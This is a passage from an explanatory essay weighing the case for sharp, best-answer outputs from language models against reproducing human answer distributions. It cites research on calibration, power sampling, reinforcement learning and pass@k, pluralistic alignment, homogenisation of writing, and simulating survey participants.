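| Several answers per context (Groot and colleagues) | Yes, in training | Yes, on new Provo passages | Large fall in factual accuracy for Mistral, mostly from the fine-tuning itself |
| Fine-tuning on survey answers (Skobelev and colleagues) | Yes, in training | Not tested | Not tested |
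| Spectrum Tuning | No, but it needs varied answers to many other tasks | Yes, equal to or better than the base model in 20 of 21 comparisons | Generally weaker than an assistant on general tests |
| Reward based on the group (Arabi and colleagues) | No, but training needs known target shares | Partly | Very small, or about 2 points on MMLU |
| Verbalized sampling | No | Yes for variety, with mixed results | Some loss, smaller in large models |
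| Labels from pretraining (Springer and colleagues) | No | Yes for variety, but not tested against human shares | About a point or less on average |

The methods that need no human answers have the least evidence of matching the spread of human answers. Their tests on stories and poems measure how much the texts differ, so a model can pass by varying in ways that people don't. Nearly all direct comparisons of how often models and people give each answer involve single words or short lists of options, where researchers can count the answers.

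Spectrum Tuning has been tested on the broadest range of unseen data, which matters for a new survey question. But its advantage on opinions is small when only valid answers are compared, and a researcher who can read a base model's probabilities can restrict them to the listed options without any training. If the exact shares matter, the only way to check either model is to survey some of the people whose answers it predicts.

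## The case for giving the best answer every time

A model that reproduces a spread of answers can still be a poor assistant. Suppose a user asks whether a statement is true, and the model gives it an 80% probability of being true. If the model samples its reply from that probability, one user in five gets a "no". Paul Christiano argued in a reply to *Mysteries of mode collapse* that an assistant should instead say "probably" every time, because its job is to do what the user asked as well as it can.

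The argument has three premises:

1. Somebody who puts a question to an assistant wants an answer, not a draw from the answers that different people might give.
2. The assistant can put its uncertainty into words, so it doesn't need to express it by varying its replies.
3. Choosing between answers at random adds errors that a fixed choice of the best answer avoids.

If these arguments hold, a very sharp distribution over replies is not a flaw in itself. When an assistant always answers a question with "probably", its distribution over replies has zero entropy, but the reply still describes the uncertainty correctly.

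Christiano applied the same reasoning to goals. Another commenter had suggested that a base model's variety reflects the range of people's goals. Christiano agreed that a base model behaves somewhat as if it picked a goal at random and then pursued it, but he would rather choose the goal, or aim for a combination of several, than sample one from web text. He also pointed out that people who use base models usually lower the temperature or cut off unlikely tokens anyway. Those methods have their own faults, such as the loops that Holtzman and colleagues found, so a model that doesn't need them would be better.

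### What random choice costs

Take 100 questions on which the model gives "yes" a probability of 80%, and suppose it is well calibrated, so "yes" is correct for 80 of them. Always answering "yes" gets 80 right. Sampling gives "yes" to 64 of those 80 questions on average, and "no" to 4 of the other 20, which makes 68:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

This is the collision probability from the previous section. With two possible answers, the loss from sampling is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when the better one has a probability of 75%. There is no loss at 50%, and the loss at 99% is about one point.

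The Brier score also accounts for stated uncertainty. It is the squared difference between the stated probability of "yes" and the outcome, which is 1 if "yes" is correct and 0 if it isn't. A flat "yes" or "no" counts as a probability of 1 or 0.

| Reply | Correct, if the user acts on the likelier answer | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "80% likely" every time | 80% | 0.16 |
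| "Yes" every time | 80% | 0.20 |
| "Yes" in 80% of replies, "no" in 20% | 68% | 0.32 |

The score also understates how useful the stated probability is. Somebody who asks whether a mushroom is edible can decide not to eat it if the answer is "80% likely", but wouldn't learn of the risk from a flat "yes".

The calculation applies only when there is a right answer. If somebody asks which drink the next person will write in the kettle sentence, always answering "tea" is right 70% of the time and sampling is right 58% of the time. If they only want the sentence finished, "coffee" isn't an error, so sampling is no worse than always answering "tea".

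### More than one attempt

Repetition loses its advantage if the user can make several attempts and recognise the right answer. With two independent samples, the chance that at least one is correct is

0.8 × (1 − 0.2²) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.84

whereas saying "yes" twice still succeeds 80% of the time. Christiano listed this among the reasons to want variety, since a user may pick a favourite from several completions, or a program may take a majority vote over several chains of reasoning. The two uses have different limits:

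| Attempts | Same answer every time | Sampling, with a way to recognise the right answer | Sampling, with a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 68% | 68% |
| 3 | 80% | 89% | 74% |
| 5 | 80% | 93% | 77% |

A vote can only find the model's most probable answer, so in this example it approaches 80% but never exceeds it. Voting is still useful for problems that take many steps, because nobody can read the most probable final answer from the first token's probabilities.

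Random sampling isn't the best use of two attempts either. On a yes-or-no question, a model that answers "yes" first and "no" second is certain to be right once. This is little use here, because anyone who can recognise the right answer doesn't need the model. Varying the attempts matters more for computer programs, where running a test is often much easier than writing the code. A user who can test programs would do better with deliberately different attempts than with independent samples, which may repeat one another.

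The web page *mode collapse* objects that when a model's outputs have narrowed too far, even raising the temperature no longer gives the user different attempts to search through.

### Losing the confidence signal

Christiano also doubted that text-davinci-002 could carry out the plan. He expected it to say "yes" every time instead of "probably", because it wasn't competent enough to express its uncertainty. A user then couldn't tell an 80% "yes" from a 99% one. The user might instead read the confidence from the model's probabilities, but he thought this would work only for the base model.

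There is now good evidence for the claim about base models. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and occasionally "Rome". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 replies to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning. The model's semantic confidence is the share of replies in the largest group. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy. For example, the most common answer should be correct on 70% of the questions where its share is 70%.

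Log loss doesn't mention groups of meanings, so it isn't obvious why training would produce this. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer 70% on many questions, but that answer is correct on only 60% of them. Moving the favourite's share down to 60% would reduce the log loss by

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.02 nats per question.

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training on log loss shouldn't leave such easy improvements unused. But to make the adjustment, the model needs information, before it writes the first word, about how its answers will be distributed. The researchers proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind is left. Their claim that training finds the improvements rests on weaker proofs and on experiments.

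The experiments covered more than 650 combinations of model, question set and style of reply, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters:

- **Base models** were nearly all well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including those with under a billion parameters.
- **Assistants** were often miscalibrated, and typically overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than one that also had preference training. This fits the explanation, because only the preference stage abandons log loss.
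- **Step-by-step reasoning** upset the calibration of base models on mathematics, but in the opposite direction. On school problems the most common answer was almost always correct, while its share was well below 100%.

Calibration here means agreement with correct answers, so the result doesn't show that the shares match those of people. It also doesn't support replying at random, since semantic accuracy measures how often the most common answer is correct. A program could draw 50 replies without showing them to the user, then display the most common one with its share as the confidence. If a model answers "yes" 50 times out of 50 but is right only 80% of the time, the program would report a confidence of 100%.

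### A reward for one answer at a time

Preference training usually scores a prompt with a single completion. Christiano called this a limitation, because what people want from one completion depends on the others. Someone who asks five times for a cat's name doesn't want the same name five times, but a rater who sees one reply at a time will give the best name the highest score every time. Christiano thought a model might need orders of magnitude more ratings to learn a sensible random strategy.

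Arabi and colleagues' reward avoids this by comparing each answer with the rest of its group. A defender of the "probably" argument could therefore reply that developers can make variety part of the objective for requests where it is worth having, without keeping randomness everywhere else. Christiano himself thought OpenAI should offer both kinds of model while improving the assistant until few people needed the base model. He conceded that the assistant was clearly worse at writing plausible continuations of ordinary text.

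### Sharpening whole answers

The calculations above assume that the model's probabilities are right. Researchers have to test whether a real model gets more answers right when it concentrates on its most probable ones. Most of these tests use mathematics, programming and science problems, whose answers a program can check.

There is a simple reason why it might. Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, point out that the correct answer can be more probable than any single wrong one while the wrong answers together are more probable still. Suppose the correct answer has 30% and seven wrong ones have 10% each. Plain sampling is right 30% of the time. If a program raises every probability to the fourth power and rescales, the correct answer gets

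0.3⁴ / (0.3⁴ + 7 × 0.1⁴) = 92%.

If a wrong answer had the 30% probability and the correct one had 10%, the same sharpening would reduce accuracy from 10% to about 1%. Sharpening therefore helps only where the model's most probable answers tend to be correct.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, applied this operation to complete responses and called it power sampling. It is the same as the whole-text temperature that Braverman and colleagues studied. To show how it differs from an ordinary temperature setting, Karan and Du use an example in which every text is two tokens long and each token is either a or b. The text "ab" has a relative weight of 40, "ba" and "bb" have 25 each, and "aa" has 0.

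| | Texts that start with a | Texts that start with b |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 40 (44%) | 25 + 25 = 50 (56%) |
| Power sampling with exponent 2 | 40² = 1,600 (56%) | 25² + 25² = 1,250 (44%) |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 40² = 1,600 (39%) | (25 + 25)² = 2,500 (61%) |

The temperature setting adds up the probabilities of everything that could follow b before squaring, so b becomes more likely. Power sampling squares the probability of each complete text first, which favours a because it leads to the most probable text. In a mathematical argument, b might be a vague step with many mediocre continuations, and a might be a step that commits the argument to one good method. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes the next-token probabilities under power sampling as low-temperature probabilities, rescaled by how likely the continuations are.

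No computer can do this exactly for real texts, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their program extends the response by a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, and rewrites everything from there. It keeps or rejects the rewrite by a rule that favours the version with the higher probability under the original model. After ten attempts, it moves on to the next block. The method uses no correct answers or further training.

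The table gives the accuracy of a single response from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from 2024. The last row is for the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

| | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
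| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling achieved 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning on mathematics, and it did better on programming, which the training hadn't covered. However, ordinary sampling at a low temperature achieved two thirds of the gain on mathematics. The extra accuracy from power sampling also requires nearly nine times as many tokens.

Power sampling did worse on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of the base model Qwen3-4B on 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school contest. On the 30 problems from 2025, power sampling got 13.8% right, greedy decoding 13.3% and ordinary sampling 9.6%. On the 90 older problems, power sampling and ordinary sampling both got 10.0%, and greedy decoding got 11.1%. Power sampling favors very probable text, which includes loops as well as good reasoning. It raised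 the share of responses that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%.

A developer can also build the sharpening into the model. Potraghloo and colleagues trained models on their own responses, giving more weight to those that power sampling favours, again without using correct answers. This raised accuracy on MATH500 by up to 23 percentage points. With a single response, the trained model achieved 94% of the gain that the original model got from searching over 16 candidates. The researchers caution that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their main test model, improves under many kinds of training, even with rewards unrelated to correctness. But they also found gains in other model families, which makes the result more convincing.

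Even when the user sees only one answer, variety can help in finding it. Some versions of power sampling develop many candidates at once, and from time to time delete the less probable ones and copy the others. In *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) made the deletions gentler, so that more distinct lines of reasoning survived, and then chose the answer that the most distinct lines had reached. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and test, at least one correct candidate survived more often than with the earlier method. The final answer was at least as accurate in 14 of the 15, with gains of up to 10.6 percentage points.

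### One attempt against many

Reinforcement learning gives the best single answers on mathematics in Karan and Du's table, but it may also stop the model from solving problems that it used to solve occasionally. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts is correct. For example, a base model might solve one problem in 50% of attempts and a second in 2%, while the trained model always solves the first and never the second. On a single attempt, the trained model scores 50% and the base model 26%. With 128 attempts, the trained model still scores 50%, but the base model scores 96% because it has about a 92% chance of solving the second problem at least once.

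Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in open models from several families, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models were better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

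Lucky guesses don't seem to explain much of this. A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. The researchers conclude that training helped the model more reliably find solutions it could already reach, and did not add new ones.

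More recent work has found the same effect. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's score by 2.1 percentage points with a single attempt and by about 4.8 points with 4 to 16 attempts, but lowered its score with 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. A user who makes up to 16 attempts would still prefer the trained model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that the training changed models' output distribution but not their internal representations of arithmetic errors.

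Others dispute that reinforcement learning can only sharpen the base model's distribution. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and some became solvable during training. Over time the model also stopped solving other problems, which hid the gain in the overall score. However, training may only have made rare successes more common on some of the newly solved problems, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

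The timing of reinforcement learning may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying it directly to a partly pretrained model raised the model's score both with one attempt and with 32 attempts. The usual sequence, with supervised fine-tuning first, produced only sharpening. The suggested reason is that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same problems, leaving less to discover.

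*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes an obstacle to ordinary reinforcement learning at the edge of a model's ability. If no attempt at a problem is correct, there is no success to reward. The paper argues that such problems need extra structure before rewards can help. On either view of what training adds, it usually improves the first answer, which is the result the "probably" argument favors. People who can make dozens of attempts and check them lose out.

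### Concentration as an aid to long texts

Another argument for sharpness is that it helps a model keep long texts coherent. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Predicting vs. Acting* that a writer of long texts has to be able to predict its own later choices. A model can't prepare for its next paragraph if that paragraph could be anything. A model that predicts other people's text, by contrast, must keep open every continuation that people might write.

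Llama 2 and OLMo models trained on human feedback were worse than their base models at predicting every kind of human text tested, including conversations with assistants, and further training on the same kinds of text didn't close the gap. But the text they generated themselves was very predictable. Their most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 90%, compared with well under 70% for the base models.

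The predictability was concentrated in particular phrases. Li and colleagues drew 100 responses to each of 80 prompts and adjusted the sampling so that both kinds of model used a similar variety of short word sequences. In the trained model, the most common sequence of ten tokens still appeared in about 60% of the responses to a prompt. On a question about Python and JavaScript, nearly all the responses contained the same long phrases in the same order, but the text between them varied. Li and colleagues call these phrases anchor spans and suggest that they work like the headings of an outline.

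To look for signs of planning, researchers trained a simple linear predictor to predict upcoming tokens from the model's internal state, up to three tokens beyond the next one. It was more accurate for the trained model's own text than for the base model's. This is weak evidence of planning, because more predictable text is easier to predict by any method. The shared phrases might also be stock formulas from the training data that contribute nothing to coherence.

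Even if long texts need an outline, different responses needn't share one. A model could choose at random among ten equally likely outlines and then follow its choice closely. Its uncertainty at the start would be ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, and nearly every later token could still have a probability close to 100%. The models that Springer and colleagues trained work similarly, drawing a location and characters before they write the story. Coherence is a reason for a model to be sharp once it has chosen an outline, but not a reason to give everyone who sends the same prompt the same outline.

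## The case for reproducing human variety

The case for giving one best answer is strongest when someone can check the answer. But people also use language models to explore questions on which reasonable people disagree, to help write stories and essays, and to predict what other people would say. Each of these uses supports an argument for reproducing human variety, though not always the same kind. A model can give many different answers without matching how often people give each one.

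### Representing people who disagree

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses an invented example to show what it could mean for a model to respect disagreement. A city is deciding whether to expand its car-free streets. Half of the residents want to expand them broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want to keep them as they are.

The argument from representation assumes that such disagreement is reasonable, so no single reply is the correct one. It also assumes that a system serving all the residents shouldn't quietly take one side. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, object that preference training fits a model to the average rater, which treats disagreement among raters as noise. They define three alternatives:

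- **Overton pluralism** means giving all the reasonable answers. A single reply would set out all three positions on the streets. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- **Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from a requested perspective. If a user asks the model to put people with limited mobility first, it argues from that priority.
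- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each response as often as a chosen population would. Half of the model's replies would favour broad expansion and a fifth would favour no change.

Only distributional pluralism requires matched frequencies. A model that gives everyone the same survey of the three positions could be perfectly Overton pluralistic even though its entropy is zero, like that of the assistant that always answers "probably". Wu and Bodhwani would judge its reply by coverage, the share of people's views that it includes, and by validity, the share of its views that people actually hold. A reply that gives four views, including two of the residents' three, has a coverage of 2/3 and a validity of 1/2.

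Matched frequencies seem the worst of the three options for somebody who wants advice. The replies represent the city only when taken together, and that person usually sees just one. Under distributional pluralism, one resident in five would read a case for leaving the streets alone and might never learn that most residents disagree. Sorensen and colleagues themselves suggest Overton pluralism for advice. Their examples for distributional pluralism are mostly population simulations and trial runs of surveys, where the user wants to know about the population rather than the streets.

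Matching a population also means matching its prejudices and mistakes. If 3% of people would give a bigoted answer to a question, a matched model would give it about 30,000 times in a million replies. Sorensen and colleagues concede this and suggest first limiting the model to reasonable answers. That works for slurs, but it is harder for an opinion that many people hold and many others call bigoted. Whoever decides which answers are reasonable also decides which disagreements the model reproduces, and the model's distribution of answers no longer matches the population's.

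Somebody must also choose which population the model should match, and for a general assistant there is no obvious choice. Averages make this choice easy to overlook, as in the example where 80% of British respondents and 20% of American respondents wrote "tea". Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model could swap two such groups, giving "tea" 20% of the time for the British and 80% for the Americans. Its total variation distance (TVD) from the whole population would be 0, but its TVD from each group would be 0.6. A low TVD can also hide the loss of a minority answer. If people split 70/20/10 among three answers and a model splits 70/30/0, the TVD is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that 10% of people chose.

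The third difficulty is randomness, which Sorensen and colleagues accept is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to advise applicants, and the staff disagree about a borderline rule. If the model matches the spread of the staff's opinions, two people with identical cases can get opposite advice. This is unfair to one of them, even though the model gives each answer in the same proportion as the staff.

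Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by 14 October 2026 and found 29 that named both a form of pluralism and a real group of people to compare a model with. Some of these works tested more than one combination, which gives 38 entries:

| | Whole population | Countries and regions | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

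The numbers describe only their sample, not the whole field, but the form that best suits advice has the fewest entries. None of the Overton entries involved checking whether a reply covers the views held in a particular country or subgroup.

Better measurement alone wouldn't complete the argument. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, learning what people believe is different from deciding how a system should act on it. A tool for public debate, for example, might deliberately give neglected arguments more space than their share of supporters. Anyone who wants a model to voice each view in proportion to its support therefore needs a separate reason for using those proportions.

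### When millions of people use the same model

A model that always suggests tea might have a large effect on what people drink if many of them use it and adopt some of its suggestions, whereas a person who always suggests tea has little effect. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati (2025) expects people's writing and thinking to converge as they rely on the same models in more contexts.

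Suppose half of all people finish the kettle sentence themselves, splitting 70/30, and the other half copy the 95/5 model. The share of "tea" rises to 82.5%, and the chance that two people give different answers falls from 42% to 29%. If the model matched the human shares and drew a new answer for each user, that chance would stay at 42%.

Randomized experiments give the best evidence that people converge. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had 293 people write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories.

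Access to up to five ideas raised the stories' ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness by 9.0%, compared with stories by writers working alone. Usefulness here covers suitability for the audience and prospects of publication. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test beforehand gained the most, and high scorers gained little.

The ideas also made the stories more alike. Doshi and Hauser used embeddings to score each story's similarity to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one idea raised the score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The scores of the unaided stories spanned 8.1 points, so these increases amount to 11% and 9% of that range. The stories also moved closer to GPT-4's ideas, which suggests that writers anchored on what they had read. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer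 gains from the ideas but writers as a group produce a narrower range of stories.

Models also narrow style when they edit people's writing. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues used 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all from before ChatGPT. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rephrase each text or correct its grammar. They then scored the complexity of the writing in each version and compared how much the scores varied before and after the edits.

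The variance fell significantly in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, source and instruction, by 21% to 50% according to Sourati and colleagues. The one clear exception was when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, which raised the variance by 23%. The rewritten texts mostly kept their meaning, with 87% scoring above 0.95 for similarity to the original. This experiment shows what happens when a model edits everything, but real writers can reject its changes.

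Most of the study's more than 880,000 texts belong to a different test, which compares writing before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Sourati and colleagues followed Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts month by month from 2018. After the release, the variance in complexity fell relative to its earlier trend in all three types of text.

This comparison is weaker evidence, because other things also changed after 2022. The variance among abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT. Among news articles, variance dropped suddenly at the release, which is odd if the cause was gradual adoption, and the share of articles that a detector flagged as AI-written didn't significantly predict later variance. It did for abstracts and Reddit stories, but the Reddit test used the previous 20 months of each series, which is a lot for 83 months of data. We'd expect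 this pattern if models were narrowing people's writing, but it can't show how much of the fall they caused.

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies comparing people who worked with AI to people who worked without it. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports that AI-assisted work was more alike by an average of 0.334 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI-assisted piece will be more similar to its group than a randomly chosen unaided piece is to its own about 59% of the time. The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, contrasts improving public transport with listing creative uses for a paperclip.

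The review also found a small effect in real-world comparisons, such as between essays written before and after AI tools became popular. It found some sign that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using AI. Both findings rest on few studies, and de Rooij and Biskjaer treat them as tentative.

A small effect in an experiment could become more noticeable as more people use AI. Everyone in an experiment's assisted group has access to the model, but if 10% of a population uses it, only 1% of pairs consist of two users. That share rises to 25% when half the population uses it, and to 81% when 90% does. Using different companies' models would help little, since their answers are alike too.

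### Whether matched sampling would stop the convergence

In the kettle example, matching the human shares stops the convergence completely. It might do much the same for story ideas if each writer received one idea drawn independently from a distribution as wide as the human one. Writers would still anchor on the ideas they read, but those ideas would differ. None of these experiments tested such a model. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, writers with up to five ideas converged about as much as those with one, but all the ideas came from GPT-4, so this result is weak evidence about ideas from a wider source.

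Matching could still fail if people choose among several suggestions. Suppose a matched 70/30 model gives each user five words for the kettle sentence, and everyone picks "tea" whenever it is on the list. The chance that it is missing is

0.3⁵ = 0.2%

so 99.8% of users write "tea". The model's answers are as varied as people's, but users' shared taste removes the variety. In practice people's tastes differ, which would weaken this effect.

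A model that edits people's writing can preserve the overall spread of word choices and still erase the differences between authors. Suppose 70 of 100 people always write "tea" and 30 always write "coffee", and an editing tool replaces each person's word with a random draw from the same 70/30 split. On average, the shares stay the same, but 42% of people end up with a word they wouldn't have chosen.

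Sourati and colleagues found evidence of a related loss. They trained classifiers to infer traits such as age, personality and political affiliation from people's writing, then applied them to versions a model had rewritten. Accuracy, measured by a standard score from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06 on average. For age group it fell from 0.351 to 0.260, barely above the 0.244 expected from guessing. After rewriting, the classifiers also erred systematically, more often labelling writers as older, male and Democratic.

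These classifiers had learned only from original texts, so they may have missed some surviving traces of the author. Losing those traces can also protect writers, because employers and governments can use them to discriminate against people or monitor them. But a writer who wants to keep a personal style needs a model that edits as that writer would. Editing this way is closer to steerable pluralism than to matching a population.

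How people work with a model probably matters too. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2026) argues that organisations can limit the loss of diversity by designing the collaboration well. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (2026), a review of research on creative thinking, cautions that the evidence doesn't establish that a single anchoring mechanism causes all these effects. Changing the model's sampling may therefore work in some settings and not in others.

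The argument from scale supports variety but not matched frequencies. In the kettle example, people choose "tea" 70% of the time unaided, and two people give different answers 42% of the time. If half of all people instead copied a model that chose "tea" 50% of the time, the overall share of "tea" would be 60%, and two people would give different answers 48% of the time. By this argument, a model that gives rarer answers more often than people do would be better than a matched one.

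A defender of sharp models can accept all this evidence but deny that it shows any harm. Readers preferred the stories written with AI ideas, and abstracts with more uniform complexity may simply be easier to read. The evidence for convergence is stronger than the evidence that people lose something valuable because of it. However, Doshi and Hauser's readers rated stories one at a time, and such ratings can't measure what someone loses by reading six stories with the same plot.

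### Standing in for people

Researchers have proposed using models in place of people in opinion polls, user studies and psychology experiments. A company might simulate 1,000 customers to estimate how many would order coffee. The simulated customers need to order coffee about as often as real ones do, so a model that split 50/50 would be as misleading as one that split 95/5 if real customers did neither. The argument from fidelity is that a model standing in for people should reproduce the spread of their answers as well as the most common one. Of the three arguments, this one most clearly requires matched frequencies.

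Reproducing human variety also requires differences between individuals, which the overall share of people giving each answer can't show. One experiment asked people twice for the colour they most associated with words such as "chalk" and "obligation". To look for individual differences in models, *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) later asked them for two colours per word from each of 150 simulated participants.

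If everyone shares the same vague idea of a word's colour, one person's two answers should differ about as much as two people's answers. If people have their own ideas, each person's two answers should be closer together. The diversity score for a word is therefore the average over participants of

|difference within the person − difference between people| / √2

where a standard measure of how different two colours look gives the differences. People scored 15.82. None of the models that gave enough valid answers reached this score.

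Preference training made the simulated people only slightly more alike. It lowered the diversity score by about 0.5 points, so it can't explain most of the gap from the human score of 15.82. Nearly all the models without preference training had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which may already have reduced their diversity.

In a second test, people and models judged which of two things is more similar to a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Murthy and colleagues used the answers to estimate the probability that a group contained more than one concept of each word. For people, it was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models scored well below people, although a few without preference training reached the human level. Unlike people, models generally did not show more diversity about politicians than about animals.

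Giving a simulated participant an age, occupation and home town helped little. Unrelated or scrambled text before the question increased diversity more than these descriptions did, so the extra diversity looks more like noise than like differences between people. The models had only 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested newer and larger models on far more data. Its dataset, Psych-201, has nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. Each transcript contains the instructions and everything relevant that the participant saw. The researchers measured the models' log loss when predicting what each participant did next.

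Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, across three model families. The average disadvantage was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. These are small effects, but in the Qwen family the gap for instruction-tuned models grew with each generation:

| | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
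| Disadvantage in standard deviations | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The base models improved from one generation to the next, so the newest ones are the most promising stand-ins in this family. However, post-training degrades them more than it degraded their predecessors.

Post-training must also have changed which response the models ranked first, because Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models' top answers matched people's responses less often. Sharpening alone, such as turning a 70/30 split into 95/5, would have left the top answer the same and matched people as often as before. Raising the temperature can't undo a change in ranking. The gap between base and post-trained models was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's reasoning biases from text, and that training for correct answers then removes them.

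The models also received details about each participant, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire results. These details barely changed the fit, by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. Such details may still help a model match a group on average, but here they didn't help predict what a particular person would do.

Post-training doesn't have to make models worse at predicting people. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on some of the same experiments, predicted people better by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks outside its training data. The losses therefore seem to come from what developers currently train models to do.

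Whether an assistant ought to behave like a person is a separate question. Plisiecki (2026), in *Should we train LLMs to be human?*, points out that developers may have good reasons to remove some human behaviour, such as crying in the middle of a task. But a model that no longer behaves like people may also become worse at understanding what they want.

Plisiecki leaves open whether the two go together, and much of the argument from fidelity depends on the answer. Binz and colleagues measured the probabilities models gave to responses, not the shares they state when asked. If assistants can state the shares accurately, verbalized sampling may be enough for simulations, and the assistant's own answers can stay sharp. If they can't, developers could keep a base model or a specialised one such as Centaur for simulations. Either way, fidelity is a reason to have some model that matches people,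 but not to make every assistant answer at random.

### Honesty as probabilistic coherence

A broader version of the fidelity argument applies even when nobody is simulating people. Post-training adds goals other than predicting text, so someone who asks an assistant for a plausible news article from 2030 can't tell whether the result extrapolates from real news, borrows from science fiction or is just what raters like to read.

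The proposal is to keep training models as language models but make them easier to query. Developers would label texts with facts such as the author, date and type of publication, and train the model to answer questions about them. The user could then ask for a news article with a given date, or give the model an article and ask for its date. Honesty in this sense means that users know the answer to their question reflects the data.

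One test of this kind of honesty is whether the model's answers fit together by the rules of probability. Suppose 60% of the texts containing the kettle sentence are British and 40% are American, and "tea" follows in 80% of the British texts and 55% of the American ones. The overall share is

0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.70

and Bayes' rule gives the chance that a text with "tea" is British:

0.6 × 0.80 / 0.70 = 69%

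A coherent model gives compatible answers whether it predicts the word from the country or the country from the word. Suppose post-training makes a model write "tea" 95% of the time for both countries, but it still puts the chance that a "tea" text is British at 69%. If it writes texts in the same 60/40 mix, only 60% of those with "tea" are British. The two answers contradict each other, so at least one no longer reflects the data.

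Other tests work the same way. Translating a text from English to German through French should give roughly the same distribution of results as translating it directly. Two questions with the same meaning should get the same distribution of answers. The model also shouldn't infer anything from which labels a user provides. For example, if texts that state the author's country come mostly from travel websites, asking for a British author shouldn't produce a travel article.

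Variety is useful because it can reveal when a model does not know the answer. A model that has never seen the source of a claim should invent a different citation each time, and a user who asks repeatedly would notice. A model with a collapsed distribution might repeat the same false citation and look certain. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are well calibrated, which makes it plausible to use variety this way, at least for questions with short answers.

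Coherence doesn't guarantee a match with people. A model could give "tea" 95% in both countries, adjust all its other answers to fit, and pass all these tests. Only a comparison with real text, such as log loss, would expose the error. A coherent forecast of text from 2030 can also be wrong, and there is no text from that year to check it against. And since people write many false things, a model that reflects its data will repeat their mistakes unless the user asks for something more specific, such as what a reliable reference work would say.

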